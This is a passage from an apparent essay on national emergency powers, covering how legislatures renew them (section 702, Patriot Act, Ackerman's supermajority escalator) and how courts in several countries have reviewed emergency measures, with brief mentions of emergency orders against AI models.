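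Renewing a national emergency each year takes a president almost no effort. In September 2024 Biden renewed the emergency declared after September 11 "[b]ecause the terrorist threat continues", in a notice reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. Trump gave the same reason for the 25th renewal, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Julie Myers Wood, who worked on the related sanctions at the Treasury, recalls that nobody decided to make them permanent. "Renewal simply continued," she wrote, because letting the authority lapse was unthinkable. Emergencies have occasionally expired, though. The 2009 swine flu emergency seems to have ended because no president bothered to renew it.

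*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) calls for Congress to reform these powers. One proposal, which senators introduced in 2019, would end a new emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it. The president's supporters would again have to find the votes to continue an emergency. But to become law, the bill needs either the signature of a president whose power it would reduce or a two-thirds vote in each house.

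### Renewal by simple majority

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Police could hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and the home secretary, Roy Jenkins, could ban people from Great Britain. Jenkins called the powers draconian, and Parliament granted them for six months.

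Britain's Parliament kept renewing the powers in the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 for 26 years. It passed replacement Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, all of which needed renewal votes, usually once a year. Members could accept or reject the renewal order but could not amend it. The Labour opposition voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, and lost each time because the Conservatives had a majority. In 1983 Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the law for the government, recommended dropping "Temporary Provisions" from the title, but ministers kept the words.

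After the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland, a Labour government passed the Terrorism Act 2000. The Act was permanent and covered every kind of terrorism, whereas the older Acts had dealt mainly with Northern Ireland. The government had let one harsh power, to ban people from part of the country, lapse in 1998.

France took two years to do something similar. After gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the Algerian war. The cabinet can declare one for only twelve days, and only parliament can extend it, by statute. Police could search homes without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes.

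France's National Assembly approved the first extension of the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6, and parliament passed five more. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months. The threat was plainly real, but politicians also had reason to fear being the one who ended an emergency the day before an attack.

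The new president, Emmanuel Macron, ended the emergency on 1 November 2017, two days after he signed a law that put versions of its main measures into ordinary law. The authorities could still search homes, restrict suspects' movements, close places of worship and set up security zones, but Parliament had narrowed some of these powers. A judge now had to approve each search in advance, and suspects had to be free to move about at least their own town. Under a sunset clause, the four measures were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

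The United States kept most of its temporary powers as well. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after September 11 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. One of those two allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let investigators demand business records.

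In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The section came up for renewal in 2015 and lapsed for about a day that June, until Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection and renewed the rest. In March 2020 the two provisions expired again, along with a third from 2004, and this time the House, the Senate and Trump could not agree on terms. Congress has not revived them, though investigators may still use them in cases that began before they expired.

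### The lapse of section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can later search for these without a warrant. Congress created the power in 2008 and has given it an expiry date ever since, as NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) explains. Until 2026, Congress had always renewed it in time.

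Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Trump wanted an 18-month extension with no changes, while critics in both parties wanted a warrant requirement. Congress passed short extensions to allow more talks. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal to 2029, in a bill that also barred the central bank from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate refused to take it up, by 47 votes to 52, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that seven Republicans voted with the Democrats that day.

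By then the argument was partly about who would hold the power. Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to support any extension until he withdrew the choice. LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports that the House rejected a temporary extension by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans voting against it. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

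Surveillance continued almost unchanged after the law expired. An earlier renewal allowed collection to continue until the annual court certification ran out, and a court had issued one in March. In *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, Shutt quotes Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union, who expected no immediate consequences, and Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, who warned of lawsuits and a real possibility that collection would stop for a time. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the amount of communications collected had not declined substantially. He still wanted a quick renewal because internet companies might start refusing to comply.

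The real deadline is therefore 17 March 2027. A grace period like this protects the public from a gap in intelligence caused by a quarrel over an appointment. It also removes much of the pressure that makes a sunset clause useful, because members who vote to let the power lapse know little will happen for nine months.

Supporters of section 702 have responded by trying to avoid a separate vote on it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said in November that the only way to renew it in 2026 was to attach it to a larger bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some want to use the annual defence bill, before a new Democratic majority that would probably reform the section takes its seats. More than two dozen civil liberties groups have asked the leaders of both parties to keep it out of any must-pass bill (Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats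 Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*). If the plan works, members of Congress who want to vote against warrantless searches will have to vote against the whole defence bill.

### Rising majorities

A government with a reliable majority can keep renewing an emergency by simple majority indefinitely, however often votes are held. Ackerman proposes a supermajority escalator, under which the majority needed for renewal rises over time. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks at most if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, an extension would need 60% of the votes for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every two months from then on.

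If a parliament has 100 members, 58 in government and 42 in opposition, and everyone votes, the government needs 51 votes for each simple-majority renewal. It can lose seven of its own members and still keep renewing the emergency until the next election. The table shows what happens under Ackerman's rule if the first period lasts two months.

| Months covered | Votes needed | Opposition votes the government must win |
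|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 51 | None |
| 3 and 4 | 60 | 2 of 42 |
| 5 and 6 | 70 | 12 of 42 |
| 7 and 8, and every two months after | 80 | 22 of 42 |

An opposition that held together could end the emergency after nearly ten weeks, including the week in which the executive acted alone. To extend it beyond six months, the government would have to win the votes of more than half of the opposition, and do so again every two months.

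Ackerman expects this to change behaviour well before the last vote. A president who knows he will soon need his opponents has reason to use the powers gently. He also cannot easily campaign as the country's only defender if the emergency depends on the other party's support. Nervous legislators can vote for the emergency just after an attack, when it would pass anyway, and point to that vote to defend themselves when they later help to end it.

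It matters whether the percentages apply to all members or only to those present. If they applied only to members present, the government with 58 seats could reach 60% by keeping four opponents away, 70% by keeping 18 away, and 80% by keeping 28 away. This is a practical worry because Gandhi's police had arrested members of parliament. South Africa's section 37 avoids the problem by requiring 60% of all members of the Assembly.

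A government could also let an emergency lapse and declare a new one, which would need only a simple majority again. To limit this, Ackerman proposes in a footnote that the required percentage fall after a lapse only as fast as it had risen, by one step every two months. In the example, a government that failed to get 60 votes would have to wait two months before 51 were enough. It could still have emergency powers roughly half the time, two months on and two months off, if the trigger allowed it. Ackerman's trigger would usually prevent that, because it requires an actual large terrorist attack.

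Once the escalator raises the threshold to 80%, 21 members of the parliament in the example could end an emergency that the other 79 thought necessary, or demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes. Ackerman replies that huge majorities would still form if terrorists kept striking with devastating effect. He admits that a government that needs opposition votes would be more tempted to hide its mistakes, so he would give the opposition most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document.

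In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticise the idea of a separate constitutional regime for emergencies. Ackerman considers a related objection, that officials who have elaborate emergency procedures will use them for middling crises. He thinks the alternative is worse, because courts that approve harsh measures after each attack set precedents that never expire.

The escalator also does not help where one party holds nearly every seat. In El Salvador, Bukele's party and its allies, with 57 of 60 deputies, would have the votes needed at every step.

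South Africa adopted the first escalator in any constitution, after years of emergency rule under apartheid. Under section 37, a declaration lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A majority of members can pass the first extension, but every later one needs 60%. Ackerman worried that 60% was too low, because the African National Congress (ANC) had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999 and could reach the required 240 alone. By 2020, when Covid-19 arrived, the ANC had 230 seats, or 57.5%, almost exactly the government's share in the example, so it would have needed opposition votes for every extension after the first.

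Instead of declaring a state of emergency, South Africa's government used the Disaster Management Act of 2002, which let a minister renew a "state of disaster" each month without a vote in parliament. The renewals continued until April 2022. This choice was defensible because the disaster law gave the government less scope to suspend rights. But the constitution's strict renewal rule restrained nobody while a minister could get much of what the government needed under an ordinary statute. No South African government has declared an emergency under section 37, so its requirement of larger majorities for later renewals is still untested.

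### A fixed end

Poland's constitution sets an even firmer limit. The president can declare a state of emergency for up to 90 days, and the Sejm, the lower house, can extend it once, for up to 60 more. Ackerman traces the limit to Poland's experience of emergency rule in the 1980s. He thinks it is a mistake, because the state of emergency must end even if the danger continues, and a government still facing it will be tempted to break the law.

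In September 2021 Poland's president declared a 30-day emergency along the border with Belarus, whose government was helping migrants to cross. The Sejm extended it by 60 days. The crossings continued throughout, and just before the extension ran out, parliament amended the ordinary law on border protection to let the interior minister close the area to outsiders, including most journalists. He kept it closed until the middle of 2022.

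Ackerman was right that a fixed end date would not make the government give up while it saw a danger, but the government changed the law instead of breaking it. The new power was also narrower than a state of emergency because it covered entry to a strip of land. A fixed end date forces a government that wants more time to say which powers it still needs and get a statute for them. However, that statute may have no end date, or may leave renewal to a minister.

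### What a deadline can still achieve

Defenders of sunset clauses argue that a deadline is useful even when the legislature renews the power, because it makes the government give reasons, reveal how it has used the power, and accept changes. The strongest example is section 215 of the Patriot Act. Snowden's disclosures in 2013 made the bulk collection of phone records unpopular, but Congress did not end it until the section was due to expire. The deadline let members who wanted reform refuse to renew the section until they got it. Without it, they would have had to pass a new law over the opposition of people content with the old one.

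The fight over section 702 has produced similar concessions. The renewal that the House passed in April 2026 required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' information beforehand, and it included monthly reviews of those searches and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. In November Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned officials to get a renewal before the new Congress met, because the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". He wants the section renewed, so his warning is good evidence that the deadline gives reformers bargaining power.

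The record on disclosure is weaker. In Britain, renewal debates led to independent reviews, such as Jellicoe's, which told Parliament how the police were using their powers. In the United States, the government has sought to renew section 702 while withholding a ruling by the court that supervises it. The ruling reportedly criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without recording these as searches. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a piece strongly opposed to the program, accuses officials of breaking the law to conceal misconduct. If the reports are right, members of Congress were judging compliance figures that omitted some searches. A renewal vote gives legislators a reason to ask for information, but they may still not get it unless the law suspends the power when officials refuse.

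Sunset clauses also make harsh laws easier to pass. In 2001 House Republicans, including the majority leader Dick Armey, insisted on expiry dates before they would support the Patriot Act's new surveillance powers. Legislators with doubts could vote yes, expecting to review the powers in a calmer year. When Congress did review them, it made fourteen of the sixteen expiring powers permanent.

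## Judicial review of emergency measures

When a legislature keeps renewing an emergency, the people it harms can still go to court. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an official act is lawful, with power to set the act aside. In a case about an emergency measure, judges may have to answer up to four questions:

1. Did the emergency exist?
2. Does the law permit this measure?
3. Is the measure proportionate, meaning no harsher than the danger requires?
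4. Was the procedure fair to the people affected?

Judges are usually more willing to rule that the law does not permit a measure than to rule that there was no emergency. They interpret statutes routinely, and the legislature can change a statute if it dislikes their interpretation. To decide whether an emergency existed, they may have to second-guess intelligence reports, and people could die if they get it wrong. But Canadian courts have ruled that their government lacked adequate grounds for the emergency it declared in 2022, and India's Supreme Court in 1976 refused to consider whether the government had obeyed its own detention law.

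### What the law permits

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of America's steel mills, hours before a strike would have shut them. He said a stoppage would endanger the troops. No statute authorised the seizure, and a government lawyer told the trial judge that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six to three. He returned the mills the same day, and the strike that followed lasted 53 days.

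The majority held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize the steel mills and had neither, though they did not deny that a steel shortage would be dangerous. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing such seizures and decided against it. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. He also warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

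Chief Justice John Roberts quoted that warning when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then taxed imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. None of the other eight verbs in the same clause, such as "block" and "prohibit", allows a president to raise money, and no earlier president had used the Act to impose tariffs.

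The government had also argued that no court could review the declaration of an emergency. The justices did not have to settle that, and they left open whether trade deficits that had lasted for decades were "unusual". Three of the six in the majority, including Roberts, said that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress for a measure of such economic importance, even under an emergency statute. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains, so Roberts's stricter rule is not binding. But all six refused to read a large new power into vague wording in an old statute, which matters to any official who stretches a statute written for another purpose.

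A government that loses on the wording of one statute can look for another. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a summary by the advocacy group Leadership Now Project, reports that the administration imposed replacement tariffs within hours of the ruling, under section 122 of a different trade law. Congress had capped tariffs under that section at 15% and 150 days, so the ruling at least subjected the president to limits that the earlier power lacked. Where the ruler's party controls the legislature, as in El Salvador, the legislature can authorise almost any measure, and a court that checks only for authorisation will uphold it.

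### Whether there was an emergency

After September 11, the British Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if he could not deport them. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids this unless a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation" strictly requires it, and the government declared that such an emergency existed. Nine detainees challenged the law in *A v. Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for them by eight to one in December 2004.

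Only one of the nine judges, Lord Hoffmann, held that there was no such emergency. He thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, had misgivings about the government's claim but accepted it as a mainly political judgment. He and most of his colleagues ruled that the measure was disproportionate and discriminatory. The government conceded that some British citizens posed the same kind of threat but did not lock them up. It also let the foreign suspects leave the country if they could find somewhere to go, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to be free. Two had already left, one for Morocco and one for France.

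The Law Lords could reach this result without secret information because they compared how the government treated one group with how it treated another. Judges can test a measure this way even if they would never say that an emergency was imaginary.

In Canada, the courts examined whether the government had grounds to declare an emergency. In January 2022, hundreds of lorries and other vehicles blocked the centre of Ottawa in a protest over vaccination rules, and other protesters blocked border crossings. On 14 February the federal government used the Emergencies Act for the first time. It banned some gatherings and ordered banks to freeze certain people's accounts, then revoked the measures after nine days. The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the declaration was unlawful. Three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil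 Liberties Association* (2026).

The wording of the Act made this possible. Under the older War Measures Act, a proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that war, invasion or insurrection existed, so there was nothing for a court to examine. The 1988 bill to replace it at first let the cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that there was an emergency. Parliament changed this to a belief "on reasonable grounds", and the minister explained that citizens would then be able to challenge a declaration in court. The Act also defined the trigger in several steps:

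- A public order emergency must arise from "threats to the security of Canada", a phrase that the Act borrows from the law on the country's intelligence service.
- The relevant part of that definition requires the threat or use of "serious violence" against people or property for a political, religious or ideological aim.
- The emergency must also be national in scale, and one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

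Canada's cabinet argued that its use of the Emergencies Act deserved deference because it was the highest level of government and had to act quickly. The judges deferred to it on whether to use the Act once the conditions were met, but not on the conditions themselves. They held that serious violence against people meant at least bodily harm, and that economic damage from the blockades did not count as violence against property. They found one clear threat of serious violence, at Coutts in Alberta, where police had seized 14 guns and arrested people on the day of the declaration. Police had already cleared the busiest border crossing under ordinary law.

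The cabinet's paperwork also weakened its case. The intelligence service had concluded that the protests were not a threat to national security as the law defined it. The judges thought this opinion deserved substantial weight, though it did not bind the cabinet. The memorandum recommending the declaration claimed that the legal test was met, but warned that this "may be vulnerable to challenge". A more detailed threat assessment was supposed to follow separately, but nobody prepared one, and the court held this against the government. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), on the blog Administrative Law Matters, observes that a government may now have to look for missing information before it declares an emergency. The blog's author had assisted lawyers for one of the challengers.

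The case was closer than a unanimous judgment suggests. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the compulsory public inquiry, had found that the government met the threshold, according to El Fakhry Tuttle (2024). Even Justice Richard Mosley, who ruled against the government in 2024, wrote that he might have agreed to invoke the Act had he been at the cabinet table. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal and two cross-appeals, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Written arguments run to May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date.

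### When the courts gave way

Courts do not always scrutinize a minister's grounds for using emergency powers, even when the law requires those grounds to be reasonable. In 1940, Britain's home secretary detained Robert Liversidge under a wartime regulation that allowed detention if the minister had "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile associations. Liversidge asked what the cause was, but in *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), four of five Law Lords held that it was enough for the minister to think he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin, dissenting, accused his colleagues of being more executive-minded than the executive. British judges later accepted his view.

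The British regulation and the Canadian Act used almost the same phrase, but the courts reached opposite results. The Canadian judges had a statutory definition to apply, and a minister's statement that Parliament wanted courts to review declarations. They also ruled almost four years after the lorry drivers' protest ended, while the Law Lords ruled during a war that Britain might have lost. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from the drafting rather than the timing.

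In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, the conviction of a Japanese American who had refused to leave his home on the west coast. The army had removed some 110,000 people of Japanese descent, and the majority accepted its claim that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. Government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Court that parts of the army's account were false, and a federal judge threw out the conviction on that basis some forty years later. On the same day as *Korematsu*, the Court ruled unanimously in *Ex parte Endo* that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal, because no statute or order had authorised her detention. The Court was willing to review the legal basis for an emergency measure even though it would not question the army's assessment of the danger.

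After Indira Gandhi's government suspended access to the courts in June 1975, nine of India's High Courts held that detainees could still argue that an arrest did not comply with the detention law itself. The Supreme Court took up the question in *ADM Jabalpur*. Justice H. R. Khanna asked the government's lawyer whether there would be a remedy if a policeman killed someone out of personal hatred, and the lawyer replied that there would be none while the Emergency lasted. In April 1976 the court still ruled for the government by four to one, holding that detainees could not challenge their detention even if an official had ordered it in bad faith.

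Khanna dissented, and the following January Gandhi's government passed him over for chief justice, although he was next in line. The judges had reason to expect this, because the government had passed over three senior colleagues in 1973 after they ruled against it. The Supreme Court did not formally overrule *ADM Jabalpur* until 2017, too late to help the detainees. The case is the strongest evidence against relying on courts, because the question required no military expertise or secret information. Even a simple legal question is hard for judges to answer honestly when the government can reward and punish them.

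### A thirty-day deadline in the Philippines

Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in 1972 and used it to stay in power past the end of his last permitted term. The 1987 constitution, adopted after his fall, allows martial law only in cases of invasion or rebellion, when public safety requires it, and for no more than 60 days unless Congress extends it. Any citizen may ask the Supreme Court to review whether the declaration had a sufficient factual basis, and the court must rule within 30 days of the petition. The court therefore cannot avoid the question on two common grounds, that the challenger has no personal stake and that the existence of an emergency is a political matter.

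On 23 May 2017, militants linked to Islamic State attacked the city of Marawi in the Philippines, and President Rodrigo Duterte declared martial law over all of Mindanao, the country's southern island group. Opposition members of Congress, led by Edcel Lagman, petitioned the Supreme Court on 5 June. The court held three days of hearings, including a closed session with military leaders, and ruled in *Lagman v. Medialdea* on 4 July, one day before its 30-day deadline. Eleven of the fifteen justices upheld the declaration. Three would have limited it to a smaller area, and one would have struck it down.

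The majority required the president to have probable cause, based on the facts he knew at the time, to believe there was a rebellion. Some errors in his account would not matter if the remaining facts were enough to show probable cause. The petitioners cited news reports that contradicted parts of that account, such as the claim that militants had taken over a hospital, but the court dismissed those reports as hearsay. The majority also let the president choose the territory covered, though the fighting was mostly in one city.

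The 2017 ruling does not show that the judges would approve anything, because there plainly was a rebellion in Marawi, where the battle lasted five months and killed more than a thousand people. The extensions were a better test, since the army had already retaken the city when Congress prolonged martial law for all of 2018 and then all of 2019. The court upheld both extensions, by 10 votes to 5 and 9 to 4. The 30-day deadline forced the judges to rule while their decision could still matter, but it did not make them examine the evidence more closely. With so little time and no independent investigators, they had little evidence with which to challenge the army's account.

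A president can also avoid the deadline by ending an emergency measure quickly. Gloria Macapagal Arroyo declared martial law in one province in December 2009 and lifted it eight days later. The Supreme Court dismissed the challenges as moot more than two years later.

### Internet shutdowns in India

On 4 August 2019, the day before it ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir, the Indian government cut the region's internet and telephone connections. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, sued because she could not publish her Kashmir edition. At first the government did not give the court all the orders behind the shutdown. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, on 10 January 2020, the Supreme Court set rules for all internet shutdowns in India. The government must publish each order so that people can challenge it. It may not suspend the internet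 indefinitely, and any suspension must be proportionate. A committee of officials must review each suspension every seven working days.

The court told the government to review its own orders in light of these rules, but did not restore the connection itself. Slow mobile internet, at first limited to a list of approved websites, returned later that month. When another group asked the court to restore fast mobile internet, the judges referred the matter in May 2020 to a special committee of senior civil servants, headed by the home secretary. 4G did not return across the region until February 2021, eighteen months after the first order.

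Elsewhere, officials have often ignored the rules. In 2023, Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, found that 11 of the 18 states that shut down the internet between 2020 and 2022 had not published the orders. Some states shut it down to stop cheating in exams. In 2021, a parliamentary committee found that neither the telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept central records of shutdowns. Access Now, which counts shutdowns worldwide, recorded 109 in India in 2020 and 116 in 2023, but its counts rely on news reports and may miss short local shutdowns.

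The ruling has had some effect. Lawyers have cited it in High Courts, and the central government added a publication duty and a 15-day limit on each order to its rules. But the judges created a right to information without making an order's effect depend on publication. Phone companies still obey unpublished orders, officials who fail to publish them rarely face consequences, and people can hardly challenge an order they never see.

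### Delay and interim relief

The table counts the days from the measure to the judgment of the highest court that has ruled so far.

| Case | Measure | Judgment | Days | What happened to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lagman v. Medialdea* | 23 May 2017 | 4 July 2017 | 42 | Upheld while in force |
| *Youngstown* | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 | Struck down while in force |
| *Anuradha Bhasin* | 4 August 2019 | 10 January 2020 | 159 | Sent back to the government for review |
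| *ADM Jabalpur* | 27 June 1975 | 28 April 1976 | 306 | Upheld while in force |
| *Learning Resources* | 1 February 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 384 | Struck down while in force |
| *Korematsu* | 3 May 1942 | 18 December 1944 | 960 | Upheld, a day after the army announced it would lift the exclusion |
| *A v. Secretary of State* | 19 December 2001 | 16 December 2004 | 1,093 | Parliament replaced it three months later |
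| Canadian Emergencies Act case | 14 February 2022 | 16 January 2026 | 1,432 so far | Revoked after nine days |

These famous cases are not a representative sample, but they show that a court can rule in under two months if it has a legal deadline or treats the case as urgent. They also show that a ruling against the government may do little for the people who sued. In *A v. Secretary of State*, the Law Lords could declare that the detention law breached human rights but could not strike it down. Most of the detainees stayed in detention until Parliament replaced the law with house arrest and curfews in March 2005.

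The harm from delay depends on what the measure took away. The government can refund a tariff. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) puts the amount collected before the ruling at more than $200 billion, while the Leadership Now Project puts it at over $130 billion. But a refund to an importer does not compensate a customer who paid higher prices or revive a business that closed, and no court can give back three years spent in prison. An AI company that has to withdraw a model for a month could win in court but still lose its customers to a competitor.

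The Attorney General of Canada argued in the *AGC Factum on Motion to Strike* (2022) that the cases were moot, or no longer a live dispute, because the emergency measures had been in force for only nine days. The Federal Court heard the challenge anyway because of its public importance (Torys, *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers*, 2024). If courts declined to hear such cases, a government could use extreme powers for a week at a time and never have to defend them in court.

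Courts usually deal with delay through interim relief, an order that suspends a measure until the case is decided. The tests vary by country, but the applicant normally has to show that the legal case is serious, that money could not repair the harm later, and that suspending the measure would do less damage than leaving it in place. In an emergency the government will say that lives are at stake, and the judge has to weigh that claim within days and with little evidence, so the government usually has the advantage. Prussia lost its request for interim relief in July 1932, and Papen had replaced its senior police officers by the time the court decided the case.

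In the Canadian case, the group Canadian Frontline Nurses sued on 18 February 2022 (Federal Court, *Canadian Frontline Nurses v. Attorney General of Canada*, 2024), four days after the declaration, and asked the court to suspend the measures. The government revoked them five days later. Justice Mosley then rejected the request as moot and "doomed to failure from the outset", according to Darpan's *Judge dismisses bid to halt federal emergency measures, calling issue moot* (2022).

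People who win early in court may still gain nothing from it. The US trade court ruled against Trump's tariffs in May 2025, less than two months after he announced the worldwide ones. But the lower courts paused their own rulings while the government appealed, so importers kept paying for almost nine more months. One of the companies that sued asked the Supreme Court on 17 June to take the case early and quickly, and the Court granted review in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2025) on 9 September. The lower courts had a reason for the pauses, because ending the tariffs and then restoring them would have caused confusion at the ports. But the pauses also kept the tariffs in force after three courts had ruled against the government.

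### Secret evidence

A government that declares an emergency usually has information it will not publish, sometimes for good reason, because publication could expose an informant or a surveillance method. Unless a judge sees this information, the government is judging its own case. Even when a judge does see it, nobody can point out what is wrong with it if the other side has not seen it too.

Britain's compromise for cases like *A v. Secretary of State* was the special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret material and argues for the detainee. After reading it, the advocate normally may not discuss the case with the detainee. A detainee accused of attending a meeting cannot say he was in another city that day if he does not know about the accusation. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights and then the Law Lords held that the government must tell detainees enough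 of the allegations for them to give their advocates useful instructions, even if the sources stay secret. This requirement applies to detention and similarly severe restrictions, and British courts have required less disclosure in some other cases.

American courts can exclude secret evidence altogether. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force claimed that the report contained military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report. When it became public decades later, it contained much about poor maintenance and very little about secret equipment. Together with the evidence withheld in *Korematsu*, this is a strong reason for judges to read the documents before accepting that secrecy is necessary.

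Canada's Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after every use, which gives courts another source of evidence. The inquiry into the 2022 emergency published a summary of its interview with the head of the intelligence service, who had told the government that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a threat. The government tried to keep such material out of court by arguing that the governor general had formally made the decision, so only the papers put before her counted. The Court of Appeal called this a fiction, since she acts on the cabinet's advice. Without the inquiry, the judges might never have learned how weak the intelligence was. However, Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, had the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion from theirs about the law.

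A developer challenging an emergency order over its AI model would usually have an advantage over a detainee in a terrorism case. The detainee rarely knows what an informer has said about him, but the developer has the model and can usually test it. The developer may therefore be able to answer a claim that the model can, say, help someone build a weapon, even if it cannot see the government's test questions. It loses this advantage if the order rests on intelligence about who has stolen the model or how a foreign government plans to use it.

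### Whether judges should defer

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges normally defer to the executive in emergencies and are right to, because the executive has more information and can act faster. The executive may panic or abuse its power, but judges can panic too, and they are less able to tell a necessary measure from an excessive one. If judges block measures without knowing more than the government, they will stop good ones along with bad ones. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergency measures permanently reduce liberty, since governments have often relaxed them, and courts have become assertive again, once the danger passed.

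The cases above partly support Posner and Vermeule's description. In *Liversidge*, *Korematsu* and *ADM Jabalpur* the judges deferred during the crisis, and the Canadian courts ruled against the government after the emergency there had ended. But in *Youngstown* and *Learning Resources* the US Supreme Court struck down measures still in force, both times because the president lacked statutory authority. The legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes described this pattern in 2004, arguing that American courts in wartime mostly ask whether Congress has endorsed the president's actions and avoid judging for themselves how to balance liberty against security. That approach requires little expertise from judges, so Posner and Vermeule's argument has much less force against it.

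The case for deference also depends on the executive using its better information honestly. In *Korematsu* the government knew more than the judges and misled them, and Canada's cabinet ignored its own intelligence service's assessment. A judge who does not know how to fight terrorism can still often detect that a report is missing or that a reason does not fit the statute.

In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus distinguishes a legal black hole, where the government acts free of any legal control, from a grey hole, where legal controls exist but are too weak to restrain it. He thinks grey holes are worse, because the government can do much as it pleases and also claim that a court has approved. The special committee on Kashmir's internet restrictions fits his description well. Officials reviewed other officials' decisions, and the government could tell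 critics that the Supreme Court had set up the procedure.

Weak review is not always worse than none. The detainees in *A v. Secretary of State* first had to go through a tribunal that used secret evidence, which Dyzenhaus criticised, yet their case reached the Law Lords and ended indefinite detention. Even weak review creates a record and gives the losing side a decision to appeal. Detainees in India had neither after *ADM Jabalpur*. Dyzenhaus's objection to weak review is strongest where the reviewing body belongs to the government and nobody can appeal to an independent court.

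Others believe that even late court rulings can restrain governments. David Cole, an American civil liberties lawyer, argued in 2003 that judges must give reasons, and that those reasons shape what officials dare to do in the next emergency. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the Canadian ruling as a notable exception to a wider drift towards government by emergency decree. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, one of the groups that sued, said that legal thresholds "do not bend, much less break, in exigent circumstances" (JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026)). That is too confident as a general claim, because courts loosened the thresholds in *Liversidge* and abandoned them in *ADM Jabalpur*.

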